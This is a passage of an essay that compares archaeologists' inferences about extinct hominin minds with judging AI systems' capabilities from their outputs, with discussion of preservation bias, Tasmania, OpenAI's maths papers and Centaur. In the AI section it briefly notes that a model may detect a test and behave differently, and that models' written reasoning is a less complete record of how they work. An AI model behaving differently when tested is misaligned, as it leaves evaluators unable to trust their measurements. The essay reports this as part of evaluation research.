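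The lists contain 256 kinds of artifact: 90 from the Hadza, 97 from the Mbuti and 69 from the G//ana. Stibbard-Hawkes broke each one down into its materials and asked which of these would survive in ordinary ground. He classed stone, bone, shell, metal and plastic as durable, and wood, bark, seeds, plant fibre, fur and wax as perishable. He counted an artifact as durable if any part of it was. In doubtful cases he chose the option that went against his own argument, such as classing horn as durable although its outer sheath rots. He also defined symbolic objects broadly, to include anything decorated, worn as an ornament or used for music or play.

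Artifacts that included traded materials had an 82 per cent chance of containing a durable part, mainly because people trade for metal, glass and plastic. Nobody in the Stone Age could trade for these, so the artifacts without traded materials are a better guide to the distant past. The table gives the average estimates from his statistical model for those artifacts.

| Kind of artifact, without traded materials | Hadza | Mbuti | G//ana |
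|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 17% | 8% | 24% |
| Symbolic objects | 13% | 6% | 34% |
| Tools for making other things | 34% | 17% | 41% |
| Cooking and eating equipment | 30% | 13% | 30% |
| Clothing | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Only seven kinds of symbolic object had a durable part. The Hadza had baboon-knuckle beads and ostrich-eggshell beads, though they no longer use eggshell. The G//ana had an eggshell headband, waistband and necklace, and a dancing rattle containing bits of eggshell that an excavator would probably not recognise as worked. The Mbuti had a ritual horn, usually made of wood but sometimes of ivory or antelope horn.

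The other symbolic objects that the Hadza and Mbuti make would rot or crumble. The Mbuti paint patterns on bark cloth, and Hadza children make dolls out of unfired clay. Some of their beads would decay too, because the Hadza have also made them from twigs, tubers and acacia pods, and the Mbuti use seeds. In more than a century of ethnography, nobody has recorded the Hadza painting on rock. Graves would not help an archaeologist much, because the Hadza and Mbuti sometimes leave a dead person in a hut and pull it down over the body. When the Hadza bury someone, they use a shallow hole or a natural hollow and leave it unmarked.

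These peoples could therefore fail published tests of whether a population had a modern mind. Klein accepts only carefully shaped beads and representational art as unambiguous evidence of one. The Mbuti would probably fail that test, and all three peoples would fail it if archaeologists disregarded beads. The G//ana would do better than the Mbuti largely because they live among ostriches, whose eggshells can be made into beads. Even then, someone has to invent the beads, which take several steps and five separate tools to make. People can also lose the technique, as the Hadza have.

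### What decay does to the order of events

Some materials survive and others decay, and the resulting distortion of the record, called preservation bias, also affects the apparent order of inventions. If hominins had started wearing clothes and pounding seeds in the same century, the oldest trace of pounding would probably be much older than the oldest trace of clothing, because pounding uses stone, which lasts longer than clothing. Tools for processing food and making other tools appear earlier in the record than ornaments. Some of that gap may be real, but uneven decay would produce a gap even if they had all been invented at the same time.

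Mobility adds to the bias. Stone and bone are heavy, so people who frequently move camp have a reason to choose lighter materials. People who stay in one place can keep heavy possessions, and many of the foragers known for elaborate symbolic objects were settled or partly settled. A sudden increase in lasting ornaments might mean only that people had begun to move less, or had started making ornaments from shells instead of seeds.

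Rare finds show how much evidence has probably disappeared. In 2023 Larry Barham and colleagues reported two interlocking logs at Kalambo Falls in Zambia, shaped and notched at least 476,000 years ago. Barham told Scientific American that he would never have thought hominins before *Homo sapiens* could plan such a thing. Stibbard-Hawkes takes the remark as an example of the common habit of presuming that extinct hominins lacked an ability until an object proves otherwise.

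### How much a missing object counts

A short calculation shows what the Mbuti figure implies. Suppose that a people makes *k* kinds of symbolic object and that each kind has a 0.06 chance of including a durable part. The chance that none of them does is:

P(no durable kind) = 0.94^*k*

For 10 kinds this is 54 per cent, and for 20 kinds it is 29 per cent. The study's 90 per cent interval for the 0.06 figure runs from 0.01 to 0.11, so the answer for 10 kinds could be anywhere from 90 per cent to 31 per cent.

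The odds formula converts this into a probability that a people had symbolic thought. If people without symbolic thought would leave no symbolic objects, and people with it would have made 20 kinds, then finding none multiplies the odds of symbolic thought by 0.29, which lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 22. If people with symbolic thought would have made 10 kinds, the probability falls only to 35 per cent. In both cases the absence is evidence against the ability, but it is too weak to establish whether they had it.

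The calculation assumes that whether one kind of object includes a durable part has no bearing on whether the others do, which is not true of real objects. All four of the durable G//ana objects contain ostrich eggshell, so if the G//ana had stopped using eggshell, they would have lost all four at once. When kinds share materials, the chance that nothing durable exists is usually higher than the formula gives.

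An object with a durable part may still never be found. It has to end up in the ground, survive there, lie where somebody digs and look like something a person made. The study counted kinds of object, not how many of each people produced, and that number greatly affects the chance of a find. The Mbuti typically have one ritual horn per settlement, whereas a single eggshell necklace contains many beads, any of which an excavator might find.

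Archaeologists can answer that they do not rely on evidence from one people. If ten independent peoples each made ten kinds of symbolic object, and each kind had a 6 per cent chance of having a durable part, the chance that none of the hundred kinds had one would be 0.94^100, or about one in 500. But suppose, hypothetically, that archaeologists find and recognise only one durable kind in 20. Each kind then has a 0.3 per cent chance of being found, and the chance that none of the hundred is found is 0.997^100, or 74 per cent. How strongly missing objects suggest a missing ability therefore depends mostly on how thoroughly archaeologists have searched, which varies greatly between regions and periods.

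### When absence is good evidence

Stibbard-Hawkes calls the usual argument a logical fallacy. Elaborate objects may imply a sophisticated mind, but their absence doesn't therefore imply an unsophisticated one. This is correct as deductive logic. The linguist Aritz Irurtzun replied that a weaker version of the argument is valid. If an ability makes an object more likely, then failing to find the object must make the ability at least slightly less likely. The forager study shows that this reduction is often only slight.

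Liu and Stout (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, similarly think that Stibbard-Hawkes attacks a straw man, because many archaeologists already treat missing evidence as a matter of probability and have criticised simple contrasts between modern and pre-modern minds for two decades. Their example is a 2023 study in which Robert Kelly and colleagues provisionally assumed that people capable of symbolic expression would leave some trace of it. Liu and Stout regard this assumption as an estimate that others may dispute, not an error of logic. They want archaeologists to combine several lines of evidence and ask what led people to use an ability at a certain time and place, instead of trying to date its first appearance.

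That is good advice, but a probabilistic assumption can still be inaccurate. Nobody had much basis for estimating the probability until someone had counted what living foragers would leave behind. Mithen's estimate rested on intuition and looks far too high for the Mbuti.

Kim Sterelny, whose own work Stibbard-Hawkes had criticised, accepted that he and others had argued too readily from missing objects. He proposed three conditions for doing so safely:

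- Archaeologists have sampled the landscape reasonably well.
- There is independent evidence that people with the ability would have had a reason to use it there.
- Regular use would have left at least some visible traces.

By this standard, we can safely conclude that nobody lived in towns 100,000 years ago. Sterelny's harder example is hafting, the fitting of stone tools to handles. Archaeologists have found many sites between 1 million and 800,000 years old, in varied habitats, but no hafted tools at any of them. A handle gives leverage and keeps the hand away from danger, almost all recent foragers have used handles, and many hafted tools have a recognisable stone part. Sterelny concludes that these hominins did not regularly haft tools and probably could not. The first conclusion is much better supported than the second, because a useful invention, such as the wheeled suitcase, can be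 within people's abilities for a very long time before anyone makes it.

Ornaments meet the conditions less well, because a seed bead works as well as a shell one. Sterelny's best case is the coast of South Africa between about 150,000 and 100,000 years ago, where shells were easy to get and archaeologists have searched well. He would infer only that people there did not use shells to signal to strangers, perhaps because they seldom met any. That conclusion is about how many people they dealt with and implies nothing about their intelligence.

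Other critics questioned whether living foragers are a fair comparison. The psychologist John Protzko argued that they are an unusual, self-selected part of humanity, since their neighbours took up farming or moved to cities. He also argued that early *Homo sapiens* made figurines and paintings that these three peoples do not. This is a good reason not to treat 0.06 as the true figure for the Stone Age. But a single modern people who would leave almost no symbolic objects behind is still enough to refute the claim that modern minds inevitably leave them.

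The lists also cover at most about 80 years, while an archaeological record covers thousands. Stibbard-Hawkes concedes that modern humans might abandon durable symbols for a while but tend to reinvent them. If so, a long enough absence would be stronger evidence that a population lacked the ability. In response, he points to Australia and the islands to its north-west, where well-preserved early ornaments and art are scarce compared with Europe, even though modern humans have lived there for at least 50,000 years. But he accepts that finds there are increasing and that his own data cannot settle the question.

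### What should archaeologists presume?

If missing objects are such weak evidence of missing abilities, the starting assumption matters more. Stibbard-Hawkes suggests reversing the usual one and presuming, until someone proves otherwise, that all members of our genus "had comparable capacities". He argues that new finds have nearly always led archaeologists to consider more groups of hominins sophisticated, which suggests that the old assumption underestimated them.

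That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. A find can show that a hominin had an ability, but no single find can show that it lacked one, so surprising finds will tend to raise estimates of hominin abilities whatever those abilities actually were. Matteo Bedetti and Colin Allen, who work on the philosophy of cognition, also objected that the earliest members of *Homo* had much smaller brains and that the range of tools and habitats grew along with brain size over about two million years. They would judge each case on its own evidence rather than apply one presumption to every species, much as researchers on animal minds have learned to do with Morgan's canon.

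Irurtzun preferred to presume that an ability is absent, arguing that no excavated object could ever refute the presumption that it is present. This is hard to reconcile with Irurtzun's other argument, that missing objects make an ability less likely. They do, so a thorough search that finds nothing can count against a presumption of ability too.

The choice between the two presumptions matters only when there is little evidence, and then the evidence doesn't establish either one. If one archaeologist is 90 per cent confident that a population had the ability and another is 10 per cent confident, learning that a poorly searched region has produced no beads will barely change either's confidence. Archaeologists would inform readers better by publishing how much the absence should shift anyone's confidence and letting readers supply their own starting point.

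Another reply defended archaeology's central role, arguing that no other discipline has access to the relevant evidence from such remote times. Genes and skulls can help date changes in the body and brain, but they don't show what anyone did. The forager study is compatible with this argument, but it gives archaeologists a reason to measure what decay has removed before they interpret what is left.

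### When the technology changes

Many claims about minds depend on a change in the archaeological record, such as from no ornaments to many or from simple tools to elaborate ones. Pain (2021), in *What Can the Lithic Record Tell Us*, uses the term "cognitive-transition inference" for an argument from a change in technology to a change in the makers' minds. Pain's case study is Wynn and Coolidge's argument for enhanced working memory.

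Arguments that a new technology reflects a newly evolved ability usually rest on minimal-capacity inferences. The archaeologist works out the least ability that the old and new technologies each required, and attributes the difference to evolution. But the earlier makers may have had more ability than their tools required. If the old tools required at least 3 on some scale and the new ones at least 5, the earlier makers may already have been at 6. The difference between the minimums therefore doesn't show how much the makers' abilities differed, if at all, just as the greater demands of building steam engines don't show that their builders had better brains than people who built ox-carts, which they did not.

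Kelly and colleagues concluded that preservation bias did not cause the rapid increase in symbolic artifacts after 45,000 years ago, so people probably did start making more of them. But they may have done so for reasons other than a change in their minds. Pain considers two such explanations for changes in what people made. The demographic hypothesis is that larger or better-connected populations invent more and forget less. The environmental hypothesis is that people make more specialised tools where they need them, for example where a failed hunt could mean starvation.

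This leaves archaeologists with two options, and Pain finds both unappealing. They could reject population and environment as alternative explanations, but there is strong evidence that both have some influence on technology. Or they could give up the traditional cognitive-transition inference, and with it the idea that changes in technology reveal anything about the evolution of minds.

The odds formula supports a position between them. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an improvement in the makers' minds would lead to a burst of new tools 80 per cent of the time, and that changes in population and climate would lead to one 40 per cent of the time without any such improvement. A burst would then only double the odds that minds had improved. If archaeologists could show that population and climate had stayed steady, and the second figure fell to 5 per cent, the same burst would multiply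 the odds by 16. A transition is therefore stronger evidence of improved minds when archaeologists have ruled out more of its other possible causes, but for most of the Stone Age they have only rough population estimates.

Yotam Ben-Oren and colleagues, who model how cultures change, report that bursts of invention and large losses can occur by chance even when minds and surroundings stay the same, because one invention makes others possible. They also point to abilities that seem to come and go. Neanderthals built ring-shaped structures from broken stalagmites in Bruniquel Cave, in France, about 176,000 years ago. Archaeologists find little more building until after 50,000 years ago, but nobody takes that gap to mean that the ability to stack things evolved twice.

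### Tasmania

The Tasmanians are the best-known case of a people whose toolkit shrank. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people once made bone tools and ate a good deal of fish, but both had largely disappeared from the archaeological record by about 3,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded, and their spears had no stone points.

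European scholars attributed this to the Tasmanians' minds. According to Annemieke Milks, an archaeologist who studies early weapons, Fritz Noetling argued in 1911 that people who did not add a stone point to a spear lacked a modern mind. As late as 1977, the archaeologist Rhys Jones wrote of a "strangulation of the mind". Milks adds that such language made the killing and dispossession of the Tasmanians look like the end of a people who were already doomed. The Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else. Simple-looking spears can be hard to use, and foragers who hunt with them begin learning in early childhood.

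In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

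change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. The term *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, which is larger for harder skills, and *β* is how much copies vary. With more learners there is a better chance that somebody surpasses the teacher. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep a skill at its current level:

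*N** = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

If *α* is 7 times *β* for one skill, the threshold is about 620 people. If it is 9 times *β* for another, the threshold is about 4,550. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, so with these illustrative values, Tasmanians would have kept the first skill and gradually lost the second, with no change in anyone's intelligence.

In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that models like this one link population size to technology only under implausible conditions. The formula assumes, for example, that every learner can find and imitate the best practitioner in the population. If children learn mainly from their parents, a few thousand other people elsewhere on the island make little difference. They also argued that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. Henrich and colleagues defended the approach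 the same year.

Comparisons between living or recent peoples have not settled whether population size affects the variety of tools a society makes. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reported in 2010 that, among ten societies in Oceania, those with larger populations tended to have more kinds of fishing tool. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71, and Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. But the pattern is loose. The Trobriand Islands had more than five times as many people as Tikopia but slightly fewer kinds of tool. In a 2005 comparison of 20 hunter-gatherer groups, Mark Collard and colleagues found that the risk of running short of food predicted the variety of tools, while population size did not.

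The Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because hunting seals and gathering shellfish were better uses of their time. Without measured values of *α* and *β* for real crafts, we can't use the model to predict which skills a population of 4,000 should have lost, so it is hard to test against this simpler explanation. Neither side in the modern debate thinks Tasmanian minds changed. But an archaeologist who knew only the tools and reasoned from technology to mind in the usual way would have concluded that Tasmanian minds had declined.

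### The career of "behavioural modernity"

Cognitive-transition inference was most influential through the idea of behavioural modernity. By the 1980s archaeologists knew that people with modern skeletons had existed long before the paintings, figurines, ornaments and bone tools of Ice Age Europe, which appeared from about 45,000 years ago. Many concluded that these people had looked modern before they behaved that way, and that a "human revolution" had then transformed them. Klein's genetic change was one explanation of the revolution, and it also seemed to explain why *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa and replaced other hominins so quickly.

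In 2000 the archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks published a long reply called "The revolution that wasn't". They reviewed the supposed signs of modernity, including blades, bone tools, fishing, long-distance transport of materials and the use of pigment, and found them in Africa tens of thousands of years before they appear in Europe. The signs also appeared at different times and places within Africa. McBrearty and Brooks argued that modern behaviour had accumulated gradually in Africa, and that the revolution was an illusion created by treating the European record as the standard. The change looked sudden in Europe largely because people who already had these skills arrived there.

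Later discoveries have mostly supported the longer timetable. Stibbard-Hawkes lists stone-tipped weapons in Africa at least 280,000 years ago, ochre use in Kenya about 295,000 years ago, and shell beads in North Africa at least 142,000 years ago. Many archaeologists still think the pace of change increased after about 70,000 years ago, but fewer now attribute this to a sudden change in the brain.

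McBrearty and Brooks had changed the date of modernity but kept the idea, which critics then challenged. Archaeologists had based the list of modern traits largely on European finds, so it favoured peoples who lived as Ice Age Europeans did. In 2011 John Shea proposed that archaeologists stop asking when people became modern and instead study how much their behaviour varied and why. He reasoned that early *Homo sapiens* probably had the same capacity for variable behaviour as people today.

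Sterelny tried to keep the term "modernity" but separate it from the brain. His 2011 account defines it as a community's collective ability to retain and improve a rich body of knowledge, an ability that depends on how the community's social life works. This avoids inferring genes from tools but has an odd consequence. The first people to reach Australia must have crossed the sea, yet they left few lasting signs of complex technology there, and Sterelny suggested that they "ceased to be modern after they arrived". If people can stop being modern after moving to a new place, it is hard to see what the term adds.

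Archaeologists have also applied the concept of modernity unevenly to other hominins. Matthias Blessing complains that they accept ornaments as evidence of symbolism when *Homo sapiens* made them but often call the same kind of evidence too sparse when Neanderthals did. Blessing argues that a single symbolic object would be enough to show capacity. That is true if the object's meaning and maker are certain, but archaeologists often dispute both for Neanderthal ornaments. Blessing would redefine modernity so that other species could qualify, and warns that if archaeologists abandon the question of what makes us human, racist accounts of human evolution will fill the gap.

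In 2026 Anton Killin argued that archaeologists should abandon the concept. They would then have to name the specific ability they mean, such as planning a hunt or using a badge to mark a group. They could then ask whether people with that ability would have left durable evidence of it at a given site.

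## How far is judging an AI by its outputs like judging an extinct maker?

Working out what an AI system can do from its finished work is much like the archaeologist's problem. Most of the systems people now argue about have a language model at their core. This is a program that takes in text and scores every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Other software builds up an answer by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. The scores depend on a huge set of numbers inside the model, which its developers set by training it on a vast collection of writing, images and computer code, much of it made by people. This collection is called the training data. A prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model to respond to.

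By itself, a model only produces text. Researchers call the software and tools around it a scaffold or harness. A scaffold may write prompts, search the web, run code the model writes, keep notes, and call the model again with the results. Together, the model and scaffold make an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts what it does next.

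### Judging a model that outsiders cannot use

An output-only judgement is an estimate of an AI system's capability made from its finished products, without access to its internals or a record of how it worked. Mathematicians had to make one in October 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 problems. They could read the papers but could not question the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the results came with the prompts, and those ten also came with a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

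Mathematics suits this kind of judgement, because a proof is valid or invalid however its author found it. For 42 per cent of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proofs establish that the system can solve some hard open problems, but they do not show how often it fails. OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 make up about 9 per cent. According to Leech and colleagues, 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems tried. A reader of the papers alone could not have worked out either figure, just as someone examining a cabinet of eoliths cannot tell how many flints the collector left in the gravel.

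Readers also need to know how each result was produced, including what people contributed. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). One exception was a result on the Riemann zeta function, which did not follow the standard procedure. A person also edited its write-up to make it more readable. A week before the release, a group of mathematicians that advises on AI had asked companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Archaeologists would like to know similar things about a handaxe, such as what its maker was trying to do, how long it took and how many other attempts failed.

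### What it means for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use "tries" loosely, without assuming that a model has intentions. For them, a model tries to add two numbers when adding is the best explanation of its output.

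They require reliability to exclude luck. Their example is a model that picks every token at random. It could in principle produce any text, but almost no claim that it has a particular ability would be true.

Suitable conditions include the right prompt and scaffold. A model may fail because of a clumsy prompt and still have the ability, just as a good judge of antique vases can fail in a badly lit room without losing the skill. Harding and Sharadin explain this with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence.

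The condition about trying rules out coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding. The user can check for this by changing 23 to 24, which should change the answer if the model is adding. The user can also replace the plus sign with the word "plus", which should make no difference. A model that has memorised the answers to a test may get every question right, but it will do worse on new questions of the same kind.

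Minimum necessary competence is a lower bound inferred from an object, whereas Harding and Sharadin start from a named task and ask whether the system can do it dependably. A single Levallois core might satisfy the archaeologist if nobody without the ability could have made it, but Harding and Sharadin would want to see many. Their notion of capability also leaves open how the system does the task, so it is closer to what Currie and Killin call performance specs than to an ability such as working memory.

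On both approaches, failure is weaker evidence than success. A model has a capability if it can succeed under even one set of good conditions, so a model that has failed with every prompt so far might still succeed with the next. An evaluator who has seen only failures, like an archaeologist who has found no beads, has to ask how thorough the search was.

The length of an output also affects which explanations are worth considering. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a 1 in 10^47 chance of producing a particular ten-token sentence. A single 199-page proof, the length of the zeta paper, is therefore enough to rule out random typing. The rival explanations for a long, correct output are that the model copied it, that a person helped, or that somebody picked it out of many failures.

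### The likeness, and who has noticed it

Archaeologists and people judging an AI both infer abilities from a product without having seen the process that made it. Both rely on a bridging theory, drawn largely from living people, about which abilities a product requires. Archaeologists watch modern knappers to learn what making a handaxe requires. Someone who reads a good proof by a machine knows what a person needs to understand to write one, and is tempted to credit the machine with the same understanding. Both also see a biased sample, because decay has destroyed most of what hominins made and a company can choose which of its model's outputs to publish.

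An artifact may also have more than one maker. The bone flute from Hohle Fels came from a technical tradition as well as from the person who carved it. Similarly, a paper by an AI agent is the product of a model, a scaffold and whoever wrote the prompt. Harding and Sharadin count the scaffold among the conditions, whereas van Duijn and colleagues point out that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear once it has a scaffold. Someone who has only the paper can draw conclusions about the combination but cannot tell how much the model contributed.

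No established literature appears to join cognitive archaeology to the evaluation of AI. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) come closest in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, where they argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of animal minds. They say that tests designed for people can lead researchers to credit a machine with abilities it lacks and to miss abilities it has, as has happened with animals. Archaeologists who write about AI may have different concerns. In *Archaeology in the AI Era*, for example, Kansa (2026) discusses how AI could affect archaeology through rising costs, dependence on companies and unreliable results.

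Animal research is a better model than archaeology for anyone who can experiment on an AI system, because researchers can test an animal again. An outsider who has only the system's outputs is in a position closer to an archaeologist's.

### Asking for another one

The most obvious difference favours the judge of AI, who can run more tests. Anyone with access to a model can give it the same task a hundred times, change the wording or take away a tool, and so measure whether it can repeat a performance. Archaeologists usually have to assume that a maker could, because they can't ask *Homo erectus* for a second handaxe.

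The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that can no longer do a task from one that still does it on some attempts. The table shows why with invented figures, in which each system attempts ten problems four times.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved on all four attempts | 6 | 0 |
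| Problems solved on two or three attempts | 0 | 9 |
| Problems never solved | 4 | 1 |
| Successful attempts out of 40 | 24 | 24 |

Both systems have a success rate of 60 per cent. But if their developers published only the best attempt at each problem, System B would appear much stronger, with nine solutions to System A's six. Someone who needed a correct answer on the first try would be better off with System A for the six problems it can solve.

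Harding and Sharadin allow that it depends on the use how reliably a model must do something to count as capable of it. A model that writes working code one time in four may be poor at programming, but producing hate speech that often is a capability its developers should worry about.

Counting attempts also makes failure more informative. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the rule that if a model fails all 128 attempts, its true success rate is probably no higher than about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent. The same arithmetic applied to Moore's 59 randomly flaked stones, but those came from a modern stand-in, whereas a model's attempts come from the maker whose ability is in question. The 2.3 per cent limit applies only to the prompt and scaffold the testers used, and a better prompt might raise the rate considerably.

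A model may detect a test and behave differently than it does in ordinary use, a weakness of repeated testing that has no parallel in archaeology.

### Looking inside the maker

People with access to a model can also examine what happens inside it. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's behaviour, evidence about what information its internal activity contains, and evidence that the model uses this information. Researchers get the last kind by altering the internal activity and seeing whether the output changes.

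Researchers found evidence of planning when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, they could detect internal activity that represented possible rhyme words. When they suppressed the planned word or substituted another, the model wrote a different second line. Archaeologists have argued for decades over whether the makers of handaxes had a finished form in mind, and they have no comparable way to find out.

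Such access could also give researchers repeated cases in which they can observe a product and the mind behind it together, which Currie and Killin think archaeology lacks. Researchers could use these cases to test a bridging theory for AI, such as the claim that a well-made couplet indicates planning. But a theory that works for one model may not work for the next, which may have a different design and training.

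This difference helps only people with access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Altering the model's internal activity requires them, so most such research has used small models and narrow tasks. Companies can study their own leading models this way, but outsiders then struggle to repeat the work.

Transcripts of a model's work are a less demanding source of evidence. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that when test scores were too close to the maximum to separate the best models, transcripts still contained signs of which models were more capable. In some subjects, these signs appeared in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. Companies do not always release full transcripts, so outsiders may be missing the most informative part. Even full transcripts are less useful than they used to be, because models' written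 reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers.

### A maker that learned from human products

Training data make it harder to judge an AI by its outputs alone. A hominin who copied a neighbour's handaxe still had to strike the stone. A language model has learned from a vast amount of finished human work, and it can reproduce or adapt that work without necessarily having the abilities that people needed to create it.

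Descriptions of colour are a simple example. A person who knows that orange is closer to red than to blue has usually seen all three. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of models trained only on text, whose internal arrangement of colour words partly matched how people perceive colours. People had written so much about colours that the models could learn how they are related without seeing any. So a sensible sentence about orange is decent evidence that a human writer can see, but not that a model can.

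In the odds formula, training on human work raises P(object | no ability). Suppose a writer with some ability would produce a certain kind of essay 90 per cent of the time, and a person without it would do so 1 per cent of the time. The essay then multiplies the odds of the ability by 90. If a model without the ability could produce the same essay 45 per cent of the time, by drawing on similar essays in its training data, the essay only doubles the odds. These percentages are invented, and for most real products nobody knows how often a model without the ability could produce them.

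The size of the effect depends on how closely the product resembles what people have already written. In one experiment that van Duijn and colleagues report, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to decode sentences written in a simple code. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. People are also better at reading what they expect to see, though a gap this large suggests that the model relied heavily on what sentences usually look like. Newer models that reason at length do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

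This makes solutions to open problems unusually good evidence. If nobody had solved a problem, the model could not have copied the solution. It could still have drawn on human methods, and the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Human mathematicians often combine known methods too. The proof is strong evidence that the system can find and carry out such a combination, but weaker evidence that it did so the way a mathematician would.

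Judging a model by human standards can also make it look less able than it is. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. A model receives each number in chunks that may not line up with the digits, and it does much better when researchers reduce this mismatch. A child who made the same mistakes would probably not have understood addition, but the model's mistakes may come from the way it receives the question. Archaeologists have some protection against this kind of error because hominins had hands, eyes and primate brains like ours. An AI resembles people largely because of its training data, and the resemblance is strongest in its outputs.

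### Forecasting without a human-like mind

Archaeologists study ancient minds for their own sake, not to predict what those minds will do. People who judge AI systems often just want to predict whether a system will solve the next problem or could do something dangerous. They can do that without a theory of the system's mind. If OpenAI's model made progress on 9 per cent of 4,000 problems, it should make progress on about nine of the next hundred, whether or not it understands mathematics, provided that the problems are of the same kind and it has similar resources.

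In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose evaluating a system's awareness, by which they mean its abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, without claiming that the system is conscious. They want these evaluations to predict how well a system will do its tasks, so they ask, "What needs to be there for the system to do x?" An archaeologist asks almost the same question about a stone tool. But Meertens and colleagues can answer it with a list of functions, which need not work as they do in people.

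Harding and Sharadin point out that behavioural tests cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Genuine understanding and a perfect imitation of it may be two such capabilities. If so, the difference between them doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, such as whether an AI's next proof will be correct, though it may matter a great deal for other reasons.

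Knowing how a system works matters more when its next task is unlike the ones it has already done. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models trained on records of taxi journeys in Manhattan, which could predict the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, the models' performance collapsed. The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions and found it full of impossible streets. A forecast based on past success would have been right for ordinary journeys, but predicting the failure on detours would have required knowing that the models had no accurate map. That is a fact about how the models worked, and it has no bearing on whether they had human-like minds.

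Assuming that an AI has a human-like mind can even make forecasts of its abilities worse. Some models have correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, although a person who could define it would be expected to manage a simple verse.

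## Which archaeological methods carry over to AI?

Archaeologists have ways to check whether making an object required the ability they inferred from it. Most of these checks also work on AI systems, and some work better on them because researchers can rerun the process that made an output or change one part of it.

### Building a rival that lacks the ability

In the random-flaking experiment, Moore produced rough handaxes without planning. The equivalent test for AI is whether a system that lacks an ability can match the outputs of a system thought to have it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this test and applies it to a model called Centaur. Another group had made Centaur by training an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1, on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices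 very well, and its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human thinking.

Da Pelo and colleagues concentrate on one experiment, a game about hunting for treasure in space. The player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. There, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly during the game. A simple learner repeats whatever led to treasure, but a learner who understands the flights will sometimes switch rockets after a success. If a rocket reached a generous alien by a rare detour, the other rocket is more likely to return there. People and Centaur both mix the two strategies.

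Da Pelo and colleagues compared Centaur with five general-purpose language models that lacked its special training. Each of these five had a file about the game to consult. For each of 300 decisions that people had made, the researchers asked each of the five 150 times what it would choose and counted how often it agreed with the person. The score in the table is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a system gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. The last column converts the score back into a typical probability.

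| System | Score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Best rival (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.54 | 58% |
| Weakest rival (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.58 | 56% |
| Psychologists' own model of the game | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |

The gap between Centaur and the best rival is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is also rough, because Centaur's score comes from its token probabilities rather than from repeated questions.

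A bigger problem is that the file listed, for each round, where each rocket would fly and which aliens would give treasure. A human player learns this only after choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's outcomes from the file as a control, the scores of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than tossing a coin. The rival models had done well by using information that was unavailable to human players and to Centaur, which works from the history of earlier rounds.

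This still refutes the claim that only a system that learns as people do could score close to 0.51. But, like the Kon-Tiki voyage, it shows only that a method is possible, and Centaur cannot have used this one. To find out how Centaur makes its predictions, researchers would have to experiment on Centaur itself. They could, for example, change the past rewards in its prompt and check whether its predictions shift as a person's choices would.

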